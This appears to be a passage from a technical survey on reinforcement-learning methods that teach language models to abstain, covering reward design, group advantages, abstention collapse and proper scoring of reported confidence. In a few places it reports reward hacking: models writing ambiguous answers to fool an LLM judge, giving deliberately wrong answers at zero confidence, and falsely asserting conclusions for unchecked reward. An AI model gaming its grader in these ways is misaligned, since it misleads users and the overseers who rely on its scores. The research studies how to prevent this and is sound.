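General exploration settings do not target abstention, but they can make any rare response more common in training. The simplest is the group size, G. With a fixed number of rollouts per batch, raising G from eight to 64 does not increase the total number of abstentions, but it gives each one more weight. A lone abstention among wrong answers has an advantage of √(G − 1), which rises from 2.65 to 7.94. The expected push toward abstaining triples, but each batch covers only an eighth as many questions.

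Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, compared groups of 4 to 64 rollouts for teaching abstention. They trained models to answer from retrieved documents, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The gains from larger groups levelled off after 32 rollouts. Their method also uses the answers in each group to estimate the model's accuracy and set the reward for abstaining, so larger groups improve the reward as well as the sampling.

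If the choice were only between answering and abstaining, sampling at temperature T would divide the log-odds of abstaining by T. An abstention rate of 0.03% would become 0.12% at a temperature of 1.2, 0.45% at 1.5 and 1.7% at 2. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because the extra probability also goes to thousands of other tokens. High temperatures can also derail a long chain of reasoning before the model reaches the point where it might abstain.

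*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used temperature more selectively. Its models had to identify a person from a face, a voice or a description and answer a question about them, or abstain if the person was missing from the profiles supplied. When every rollout in a group had the same reward, the training program sampled again at a higher temperature, but correct abstention still fell.

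| Model | Accuracy when the person was present | Correct abstention when the person was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 34.0% → 40.9% | 39.6% → 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 38.6% → 47.8% | 22.6% → 7.2% |

Both models abstained often enough before RL to learn from it, so rare sampling was not the obstacle. Oh and colleagues attribute the fall in abstention to their reward, which led the models to favour answering. Sampling more varied responses cannot correct this, because the same reward would still score them.

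### Entropy bonuses and unusual responses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. For a choice between answering and abstaining, its push on the log-odds v is

−α·v·p(1 − p)

where α is the weight of the bonus. At p = 0.0003, v is about −8.1. With α at 0.01, the bonus pushes abstention upward with a force of about 0.081p, compared with 0.75p from the reward on a question the model never gets right, when r_abs is −0.25. The bonus therefore makes the total push about 11% larger. It contains the same factor of p as the reward's own push, so it becomes weak just when abstention is most in need of help.

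Che and colleagues prove that for a whole class of additions to the objective, including the entropy bonus and the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) anchor, the push on an answer fades as the answer becomes rare. The same arithmetic applies to abstentions. They point out that the push does not fade this way if the anchor uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Such an anchor would keep a rare abstention from disappearing but would not make it common, because its push is proportional to p₀ − p, where p₀ is the abstention rate in the model RL started from. When p₀ is 0.03%, the push can never exceed 0.0003 times the anchor's weight.

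A developer can also add a reward bonus for unusual responses, but only sampled responses can receive it. Even when an abstention is sampled, GRPO removes much of the benefit, because a single abstention in a group of answers that all have the same lower reward gets the same advantage with or without the bonus. If the group includes correct answers, the bonus does have an effect, but it also raises the confidence threshold for answering unless the developer offsets it elsewhere. Unusual wrong answers receive the bonus too, and a model that guesses produces many of them.

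### Clipping and discarded groups

*DAPO* raises the upper limit on a token's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. If every batch raised the probability of abstaining by the maximum, it would go from 0.03% to 50% in about 30 batches instead of 41. But the higher limit helps only in batches that contain an abstention, and at first most batches have none.

*DAPO* also discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward and samples new ones until the batch is full. On a question that the model gets wrong whenever it answers, this would remove all the groups without an abstention, and every remaining group would reinforce abstaining. This seems to directly address the problem that abstentions are rarely sampled.

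Che and colleagues prove that it is not. The discarded groups have advantages of zero, so they contribute nothing to the expected update. If a share s of groups is useful, then

expected update = s × expected update from a useful group

Keeping only a fraction s of the samples and discarding the rest makes each step 1/s times as large but requires 1/s times as many rollouts. The expected update from the reward per rollout therefore stays the same for any group size, penalty or mixture of questions. At an abstention rate of 0.03%, the program would have to draw about 3,300 responses to fill one place in the batch.

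The method can still save some computation, since each step has a fixed overhead. It also weakens the KL anchor relative to the reward, because the anchor acts once per step and there are fewer steps for the same number of rollouts. But a training program usually limits how long it keeps sampling. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, the model was so consistent in whether it answered each question that the program reached this limit on the first step. Their proof also leaves out clipping, so actual runs may deviate from it somewhat.

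On ordinary training sets, most of the batch would go to questions of medium difficulty, which mainly teach the model to answer better. Groups with both correct and wrong answers also have unequal rewards, and they are far more common than groups with a rare abstention.

### When every reward is zero

A model that rarely abstains still does so occasionally, but *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied a task on which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. The model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches leave the centre, each ten nodes long.

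They tried four RL methods:

- Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO without the standard deviation, rewarded only correct paths.
- VinePPO started new rollouts from points within a response to estimate which steps had helped.
- Rewarding Progress did the same with a separate model, called a prover, completing the path.
- Best-of-N-aware training encouraged varied responses by aiming for at least one success among several attempts.

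All four stayed at zero on the hard graphs but succeeded on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time.

The failures show why a denser reward may not help. VinePPO can credit a step only if some of the rollouts that follow it succeed, and none did. Prakash and Buvanesh gave Rewarding Progress stronger provers, which solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. At least about half of the steps then received some credit, but the trained model still failed and often filled its responses with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model. Best-of-N-aware training became unstable because its weights on failed attempts grow very large when failure is nearly certain.

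Adding easier graphs worked without any change to the algorithm. The table shows the results with Dr. GRPO. Mixtures with several kinds of graph had an equal share of each.

| Training graphs | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| 10 branches of 10 nodes (hard) | 0% |
| Hard, and 5 branches of 5 | about 85% |
| 5 branches of 5 only | about 65% |
| Hard, and 2 branches of 5 | not learned |
| Hard, and 5 branches of 2 | not learned |
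| Hard, and all three easier kinds | learned |

In the third row, a model that had never trained on the hard graphs could solve most of them, so practice on medium ones had already taught it to search a branch, go back and try another. Once it had this skill, it began to earn rewards on the hard graphs. The easiest graphs taught shortcuts instead. When there were only two branches, the model learned to check two and then commit to an answer, and when branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up a connection in the list. Mixing all the kinds together worked even though two of them were useless on their own, so a developer doesn't have to find the right difficulty in advance.

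Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add in a blog post that supervised training on successful solutions also helped, but they left it out of the comparison to see what RL could do alone. All of these results come from one small model on one artificial task.

### Questions that call for abstention

Adding questions on which abstaining is always right and adding easier graphs both change the data without changing the algorithm. Easier graphs make the model more likely to produce a rewarded response. Unanswerable questions ensure that any abstention is rewarded, but they do not by themselves make the model abstain more often.

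The search agent in *To Answer or to Abstain* illustrates the difference. It learned to abstain from answering such questions only when it was trained without the supervised phase. The table shows how it did on ordinary benchmark questions as the share of unanswerable training questions grew.

| Share of unanswerable questions | Abstained, original model | Correct, original model | Abstained, after supervised training |
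|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% |

At the larger shares, the original model lost many correct answers. If supervised training on successful searches had made abstentions very rare on the unanswerable questions too, RL would have had few to reward, just as it had no successes to reward on the hard graphs. This is an inference, because the developers did not report how often each version abstained on these questions before RL.

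A closer counterpart to the medium graphs would be unanswerable questions on which the model already abstains sometimes, perhaps because the missing information is easy to notice. Sampling the model's answers to each kind of question before training would identify them. The shortcuts learned on the easiest graphs suggest that a model trained only on questions with obvious gaps may learn to look for those gaps and still guess the dates of obscure treaties. Including subtler questions from the start would at least create an incentive to learn more than the shortcut.

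## Changing the reward for abstaining, and the opposite failure

When a model hardly ever abstains, a developer can raise r_abs, the reward for abstaining. This raises the answering threshold and often enlarges the update when the model samples an abstention. But it changes nothing in a group that contains no abstentions, and at a starting rate of 0.03%, 99.8% of groups of eight contain none. If the model already abstains fairly often, abstention can spread until the model answers almost nothing, which is called abstention collapse.

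### What a higher reward changes

The effect of r_abs depends on the other rollouts in the group. The table gives the advantage of a single abstention in a group of eight, where a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1.

| Other seven rollouts | r_abs = −0.5 | r_abs = 0 | r_abs = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.38 |
| 4 correct, 3 wrong | −0.59 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

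As before, the size of the reward cancels in the top row, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov leave out that division, and raising r_abs from −0.5 to 0.5 then triples the advantage of abstaining, from 0.44 to 1.31. With ordinary GRPO, r_abs matters only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. On those questions, raising r_abs also reduces the correct answer's advantage, which falls from 2.56 to 2.03 in the second row over the same range.

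### A simple reward for a model that already abstains

The simplest ternary reward, +1, 0 or −1, can be enough if the model already abstains. Wei and colleagues trained two models on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with and without retrieved documents. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows the results on CRAG, with abstention rates calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers.

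| Model | Abstained before RL | Abstained, binary reward | Abstained, ternary reward | Correct before RL | Correct, binary reward | Correct, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 7.7% | 0.2% | 24.0% | 48.8% | 60.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 15.4% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 40.1% | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 12.6% | 1.0% | 32.3% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 50.4% |
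| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 21.3% | 0.2% | 66.4% | 30.6% | 35.3% | 24.9% |

The binary reward removed nearly all the abstentions, while the ternary reward more than doubled them. In three of the four cases, the share of correct answers was only about four points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary one. The abstentions were also appropriate. On a set of questions that hardly any of the compared methods could answer, the Llama model with documents abstained 84.5% of the time after ternary training, whereas after binary training it answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

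Wei and colleagues then varied r_abs for the Llama model with documents.

| r_abs | Answering threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising r_abs from −0.5 to 0 lowered wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by about one point. Raising it again to 0.5 lowered wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6.1. Abstention doubled even at −0.5, the value at which Jha and colleagues found that it disappeared on multiple-choice medical questions. CRAG questions don't come with a list of options, so blind guesses are rarely right, and the model's chance of answering correctly was probably below even the 25% threshold on many questions.

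The same reward failed when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a rule-based checker that compares strings. The trained model abstained on almost every question, answered 3.6% of them wrongly and got essentially none right. String comparison rejects many correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so the model's measured accuracy may have been far below 50%. Abstaining would then have had a higher expected reward than answering on almost every question.

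A language model can also be a poor judge. *KARL*, the paper on abstention, found that when a single judge sorted responses into correct, wrong and uncertain, the trained model learned to write ambiguous ones. The judge marked these as correct if they happened to include the answer and as uncertain if they did not. To prevent this, *KARL* detected abstentions by matching phrases and sent only the other responses to the judge.

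### The abstention trap

*KARL* tested the plain ternary reward on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, with eight rollouts per question. The table shows the results, including those for *KARL*'s own method. The last column shows the ternary reward for each trained model's responses.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
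| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −0.17 |
| | binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| | ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.23 |
| | *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −0.22 |
| | binary reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −0.26 |
| | ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 0.07 |
| | *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 0.02 |

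The ternary reward caused a complete collapse in other runs, though not in these. With 64 questions per batch, the Llama model's abstention rate quickly reached 100%. Every group then contained only abstentions, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

*KARL* traces the collapse to the groups of errors and abstentions described earlier, in which a ternary reward always favours abstaining. In samples from both starting models, these groups made up most of those that could affect abstention. *KARL* calls this collapse an "abstention trap" because the groups make the model cautious before it has had time to improve its answers.

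These groups are common. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, seven answers sampled alongside one abstention will all be wrong 48% of the time. The resulting updates are mostly correct for that question, since abstaining does earn more than answering at 10% accuracy. They do harm by also making the model abstain more on questions it can answer, and by stopping it from attempting questions it could have learned to answer.

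The Llama model had more to lose by abstaining than the Qwen model. Before training, 41% of the Llama model's answers were correct, below the 50% threshold, but training with the binary reward raised this to 56%. Answering would therefore have become the better choice on average if the model had kept attempting questions during training. The Qwen model's accuracy was only 37% even after binary training, so a cautious policy was better under the ternary reward. The model that abstained on 83% of the questions earned more reward than *KARL*'s model.

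*KARL* ranks the models by a different score:

(1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × correct

A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that always answers scores its accuracy. On this measure, the binary-trained Qwen model scores 37.0 and the ternary-trained one scores 26.0, but the ternary reward ranks the ternary-trained model higher. Whether the 83% counts as a failure therefore depends on how bad an unanswered question is for the user.

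### Rewarding abstention only when every answer is wrong

*KARL* replaces the fixed reward for abstaining with one that depends on the group:

| Group | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | – | +1 | −1 |

Under ordinary GRPO, *KARL*'s reward gives the same advantages as the plain ternary reward in most groups. The advantages differ only when a group contains all three kinds of response: correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is +0.90 under the plain reward and −0.38 under *KARL*'s.

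The new reward therefore lowers the answering threshold while abstentions are rare. When one response in a group of eight is an abstention, the abstention's average advantage is positive only if the model's accuracy on the question is below about 22%. When seven are abstentions, the reward favours the one answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct. If the model gets a question right 35% of the time, the reward therefore discourages abstaining at first but favours it once most responses are abstentions. The new reward also does not address the groups of errors and abstentions that cause the trap.

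This is why *KARL* trains in two stages. In the first stage, half of the data uses a binary reward, which produces no update for groups containing only errors and abstentions. The other half uses the new reward, which preserves some abstentions. In the second stage, all of the data uses the new reward, so the model learns to abstain on the questions it still gets wrong. The table shows how changing the share of binary data in the first stage affected the Llama model.

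| Binary share in the first stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| 50%, no second stage | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

Without binary data, the results were close to those of the plain ternary reward, as the comparison of advantages suggests. Most of the gain came from the binary data in the first stage.

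The run with 100% binary data is the clearest exploration failure in the experiments on abstention. The first stage eliminated abstentions. In the second, an abstention would have earned +1 whenever all the answers in its group were wrong, which must have been common for a model that got 44.5% of the questions wrong. The final abstention rate was still zero, which *KARL* attributes to a complete lack of abstentions among the rollouts. The run with 75% binary data ended with 47.0% abstentions, so the reward in the second stage was evidently large enough to teach abstention. However, each setting was run only once, for one pass through the data, and longer training might still have produced an abstention.

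For the reward to teach abstention, the training set must also include questions that the model gets wrong. When *KARL* trained only on questions that the starting model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the final abstention rate was 0.5%. Almost every group contained a correct answer, so almost every abstention earned −1.

### Adding to the advantage

*TIAR* adjusts the credit for abstaining after GRPO has calculated the advantages. It starts with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then measures the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempted an answer:

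p̂ = correct / (correct + wrong)

It then adds λ(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each abstention. Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment and is normally 1; it is not the error penalty used earlier. With λ = 1, an abstention's advantage rises by 1 if every answer is wrong, stays the same if half are right, and falls by 1 if all are right.

Setting r_abs to 1 − 2p̂ would be simpler, but as the first table showed, a higher r_abs also lowers the advantage of correct answers in the same group, and on hard questions these are rare and valuable. In a group of one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, it would cut the correct answer's advantage from 2.33 to 1.90. Adding the adjustment to the abstention's advantage afterwards leaves the correct answer's at 2.33 and raises the abstention's from 0.90 to 1.61. When *TIAR* tried the simpler version, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to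 66.3%, and the quality of abstention barely changed.

The adjustment leaves the threshold almost unchanged, because 1 − 2p̂ changes sign at 50%, which is already the threshold under the plain ternary reward. It mainly strengthens updates that already point in the same direction. For a lone abstention among seven wrong answers, the advantage rises 38%, from 2.65 to 3.65.

*TIAR* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 steps on 656 questions and tested it on AbstentionBench. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The adjusted version beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 test sets, with nearly the same accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two methods were equally good, the adjusted version would still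 win at least 17 of 31 independent comparisons 36% of the time. Each result also comes from a single run, and setting λ to 0.3, a value between those of the plain and recommended versions, made both accuracy and F1 collapse.

### Setting the reward from past accuracy

*To Answer or to Abstain* shows that a small reward for abstaining can make a model abstain almost every time. Its search agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a supervised phase, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly and abstained on 1.7% when the reward for abstaining was 0, but answered none correctly and abstained on 99.9% when that reward was 0.05.

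A reward of 0.05 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the model has less than a 5% chance of being correct, and the model could evidently learn to answer correctly far more often than that. It probably learned to abstain instead because it was still bad at searching before training, while abstaining took no skill. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have favored abstaining even more. Leaving aside a separate reward for citing sources, a lone abstention in a group of 16 has a positive average advantage on any question that the model gets right less than about 16% of the time. Once the rest of the group abstains, a lone answer needs more than a 50% chance of being correct to have a positive average advantage, regardless of r_abs.

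The method that *To Answer or to Abstain* proposes, AWA-RL, begins by estimating the accuracy p of an ordinary trained model on each question. The reward for abstaining on that question is

r_abs = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ − penalty

where γ, between 0 and 1, is called the courage factor. With γ at 0.2, the reward before the penalty is 0.45 for a question the model never got right and 0.13 for one it got right half the time. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive on every question.

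The penalty depends on the whole batch. The method predicts an abstention rate by averaging 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ over the questions, then compares it with the actual rate. As the actual rate rises from the predicted rate towards 100%, r_abs falls steadily to −1. As it drops from the predicted rate towards zero, r_abs rises to +1. For example, if the predicted rate is 25% and the actual rate is 62.5%, r_abs is halfway between its original value and −1, so a reward of 0.4 becomes −0.3.

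The table shows results for several values of γ. The thresholds are calculated for a batch with no penalty, assuming the estimated accuracies are still correct.

| γ | Answering threshold | Correct, no supervised phase | Abstained, no supervised phase | Correct, after supervised phase | Abstained, after supervised phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 48.4% | 30.6% |
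| 0.25 | 28% | 44.1% | 26.9% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 45.9% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 48.7% | 10.4% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

At γ = 0.2 after the supervised phase, 66.2% of the model's answers were correct, up from 55.9% when abstaining earned nothing. The share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The fixed reward of 0.2 described earlier did nearly as well on this model. It gave about two points fewer correct answers than AWA-RL at a similar abstention rate (the row for γ = 0.25).

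AWA-RL had a much larger benefit without the supervised phase, because every fixed reward from 0.05 upward led to near-total abstention. The batch penalty was probably the main reason AWA-RL avoided this. Before the penalty is applied, AWA-RL's reward for abstaining on hard questions is far above 0.05, so that reward alone would probably cause near-total abstention too. The penalty reverses the incentive to abstain before the model stops answering. It helps less when the model hardly ever samples an abstention.

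### Changing the objective

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reproduced both failures in a maze task. The agent, a small neural network, earned 1 for reaching the goal, c for retreating to a safe square near the start, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. They trained it with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. With c at 0.1, the agent almost stopped retreating. With c at 0.3 or more, it soon did nothing but retreat. At 0.2, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving.

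They trace both failures to the vanishing gradients described earlier. Instead of the average reward, their method maximises

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

where both a success and a retreat count as "no error". Because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, the exact gradient stays large even when successes become very rare.

The method estimates these probabilities by counting outcomes in each group. In a group of seven retreats and one attempt, with c at 0.4, a successful attempt gets the same advantage as under the ordinary reward, 0.525, but a failed one gets −0.05 instead of −0.35. The attempt then needs only about a 9% chance of success to become more likely on average, compared with 40% before. This protects attempts that are becoming rare, but it doesn't protect rare retreats in the same way, because a group made up entirely of errors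 still produces no update.

Arora and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models to abstain on mathematics problems. One model learned five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from the AIME competition, moving from the boldest level to the most cautious reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The prompts included explicit instructions to be cautious, which probably made the model more likely to sample abstentions than it would have been without them.

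The maze experiments compared the method with a moving reward that kept c at a fixed multiple of the agent's current success rate, which made retreating less attractive while the agent was still unskilled. The method achieved more successes with fewer errors, but the moving reward also produced useful policies. This suggests that much of the problem comes from setting a fixed reward before the agent has learned the task.

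### The race between improvement and disappearance

Bottman and Oblomkov explain how the outcome depends on what the model learns along the way. They compare a sure payoff of b with an attempt that pays r with probability p and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worth more if

p·r / b > 1

When the model can abstain and a wrong answer is penalized by λ, adding λ to every reward gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The condition then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ), the usual threshold for answering.

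If the ratio starts below 1, the model attempts to answer less and less often. But training also rewards the attempts that succeed, so p rises. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Attempts become more frequent again if p passes b/r while the model still makes enough of them, but if they disappear first, training has no attempts left to improve.

They tested the idea by having the model judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. When the conclusion did not follow, the model could claim that it did and receive a reward of b without a check. Or it could give the honest verdict with a list of everything that did follow, and receive a reward of r if a program accepted the list. In a control condition, the "lottery", a random draw replaced the program and rewarded honest verdicts as often as the program would have rewarded the starting model's. Honest verdicts therefore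 earned the same average reward in both conditions at first, but only the program rewarded the model for improving its lists. The table shows how often the final models gave the honest verdict.

| Starting ratio | Checked by the program | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% (three runs) | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |

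At 0.95, the checked models' success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which took the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 points of improvement in the sampled attempts to better work and about one point to avoiding hard cases. Before training on a harder version of the task at 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each checked run would have a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered fully, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

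The race may explain why *KARL*'s Llama model became so cautious. With a threshold of 50%, its ratio started at about 0.82, and the accuracy it reached under the binary reward would have raised this to 1.13. Answering could therefore have come to earn more reward than abstaining, if answers had stayed common for long enough. The Qwen model's ratio would have risen only from about 0.68 to 0.74, so answering would still have earned less than abstaining on average.

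In the GSM8K runs described earlier, the starting model nearly always answered, so answering was the behaviour at risk of becoming rare. With a penalty of 2.9, the ratio started at 0.94, and accuracy rose enough for the model to keep answering. With a penalty of 9.4, the ratio started at 0.78. Accuracy in the two runs at this penalty peaked at 77% and 80%, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery on GSM8K, so the evidence that rising accuracy kept the model answering is weaker there than on the logic task.

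### Other questions can delay recovery

The simple ratio leaves out spillover from questions on which the sure payoff is also the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov find that the honest verdict becomes more common only if

p·r / b > 1 + κ

where p is now weighted towards the questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ measures the opposing push from the other questions. It is large when the model is still undecided on those questions and when an update on one kind of question strongly affects the other. It shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for them.

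This explains an early dip on the logic task. In runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to 94–98%. The dip at 1.25 was almost total when the task was judging computer programs. The share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to zero, and had recovered only to 39% by step 100.

GSM8K has no unanswerable problems, so nothing in it corresponds to κ. If a dataset mixed answerable and unanswerable problems, the unanswerable ones would push the model towards abstaining on everything until it could tell the two kinds apart. The model could then answer less often at first, even on problems where answering earns more than abstaining. A developer who stopped training during this temporary drop might mistake it for a collapse.

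### Paying generously, then cutting the payment

The race suggests a schedule for training at a ratio that would otherwise be too low. The developer first gives a large reward for successful attempts, so that the model improves and its behavior on the other questions settles. Once the improved success rate puts the target ratio above 1, the developer reduces that reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the logic task. In one run, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, then cut the ratio to 0.95, with both ratios based on the original success rate. The model stayed 89–99% honest, whereas four models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. On the harder version of the task, they first rewarded only verdicts with valid support, then trained the resulting model at a ratio of 0.92. Three such runs ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47%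 for models trained at 0.92 throughout.

For a model that answers questions, the generous phase would use a small penalty for errors, and the next phase a larger one. On GSM8K, training with a penalty of 0.59 raised accuracy to about 79%. The model could then probably be trained with a penalty of 2.9, at which the ratio would be 1.06, but not 9.4, at which it would be 0.87. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the schedule on abstention. *KARL*'s run with an entirely binary first stage shows that there may be no abstentions left to reinforce by the time the developer tightens the reward.

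To make rare abstentions common, a developer would have to reverse the original schedule, setting r_abs high at first and lowering it later. The experiments so far don't show that this would work. The original schedule succeeds partly because attempts get better with practice, but an abstention on a given question earns the same reward every time. A period of high r_abs could only make abstentions more common and help the model learn where to use them.

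A convincing test would start with a model that almost never abstains on the training questions, as measured from a large sample. The generous phase would have to raise the abstention rate without added examples or a new prompt. The GSM8K runs with a penalty of 9.4 did this, but they started from 2%, which is far higher than 0.03%. The model would also have to keep answering often enough to recover after the reward for abstaining is cut. Answers disappeared within 40 to 80 steps on GSM8K, so the developer would probably need to check the answer rate every few steps.

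After the reward for abstaining is cut, the model would have to keep abstaining on questions below the target threshold and stop abstaining on the others. A comparison run should train the same starting model at the target reward throughout, with the same total number of rollouts, because extra training could otherwise explain the result. Both versions would need several random seeds, since two runs with identical settings at a ratio of 0.93 ended 35% and 76% honest.

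## Replacing the choice to abstain with a reported confidence

With the remedies so far, the model must still sample an abstention before RL can reinforce it. A developer can instead have the model answer every question and report the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is correct. Every rollout then contains a confidence that the reward can score, so learning does not depend on a rare abstention. After training, ordinary software shows the user the answer if the confidence meets the answering threshold and "I don't know" if it doesn't.

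This arrangement also lets the developer change the threshold without retraining. Because the model keeps attempting hard questions during training, it can still get better at them.

### Scoring a reported confidence

For this to work, the true probability has to be the best number to report. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and the model reports a confidence of c. A scoring rule sets one penalty for reporting c when the answer is correct and another when it is wrong. Statisticians call the rule proper if, for every p, no report has a lower average penalty than c = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

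Some natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, it is 1 − c for a correct answer and c for a wrong one, and the average is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p)

When p is below 0.5, the average penalty is lowest at c = 0. If the model gets the year of the treaty right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 for reporting 0 and 0.42 for reporting the true 0.3. Training would therefore push every report to 0 or 1.

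The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the distance. The average penalty becomes

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when c = p, and the second does not depend on the report, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In the treaty example, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.30 for reporting 0, and 0.57 for reporting 0.9.

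The Brier score is not a sufficient reward by itself, because p(1 − p) is also small when the answer is almost certainly wrong. The model could reduce its penalty from 0.21 to zero by giving an absurd year with a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding credit for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports its true probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

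Suppose all eight rollouts for the treaty question give wrong years, seven with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.6. A binary reward scores them equally, so the group has no effect on training. Under the new reward, the seven get −0.81 and the other gets −0.36, so training makes lower confidence more likely on this question.

The logarithmic score, which penalises a correct answer by −ln c and a wrong one by −ln(1 − c), is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. With the same credit of 1 for a correct answer, a model that is less than about 65% likely to be right would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues reproduced this in a small guessing game, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time and got nothing right, whereas with the Brier score it got 34.4% right.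 On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic score did not make accuracy collapse.

### One factor in the reward and the anchor

Che and colleagues explain how training can go wrong when abstaining is a sampled choice. Let v be the log-odds of answering, so that the model answers with probability σ(v), and let m be the average reward for answering minus the reward for abstaining. The reward's gradient is σ′(v)m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the p(1 − p) of the earlier formulas. They show that the usual KL anchor has the same factor. If v starts at v₀ and the anchor has weight β, the total push on v is

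σ′(v) [m − β(v − v₀)]

The term in brackets grows as v moves away from its starting point, as expected of an anchor. But σ′(v) shrinks much faster as the model approaches either edge, so the effects of the reward and the anchor both vanish there.

Suppose a model initially answers a question 88% of the time, which makes v₀ about 2, and 35% of its answers are right. With a penalty of 1 for errors, m is −0.3. If the anchor's weight is 0.01, the two forces balance at v = 2 − 30 = −28, where the model answers less than once in a trillion attempts. The anchor therefore does almost nothing to keep the model answering.

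Abstaining is the right policy for that question. The failure that Che and colleagues study is abstention collapse, in which the model also stops answering questions it gets right. In their analysis it requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose reward on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- All questions share the parameters that determine whether the model answers, and these parameters depend on a confidence signal with a limited range.
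- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

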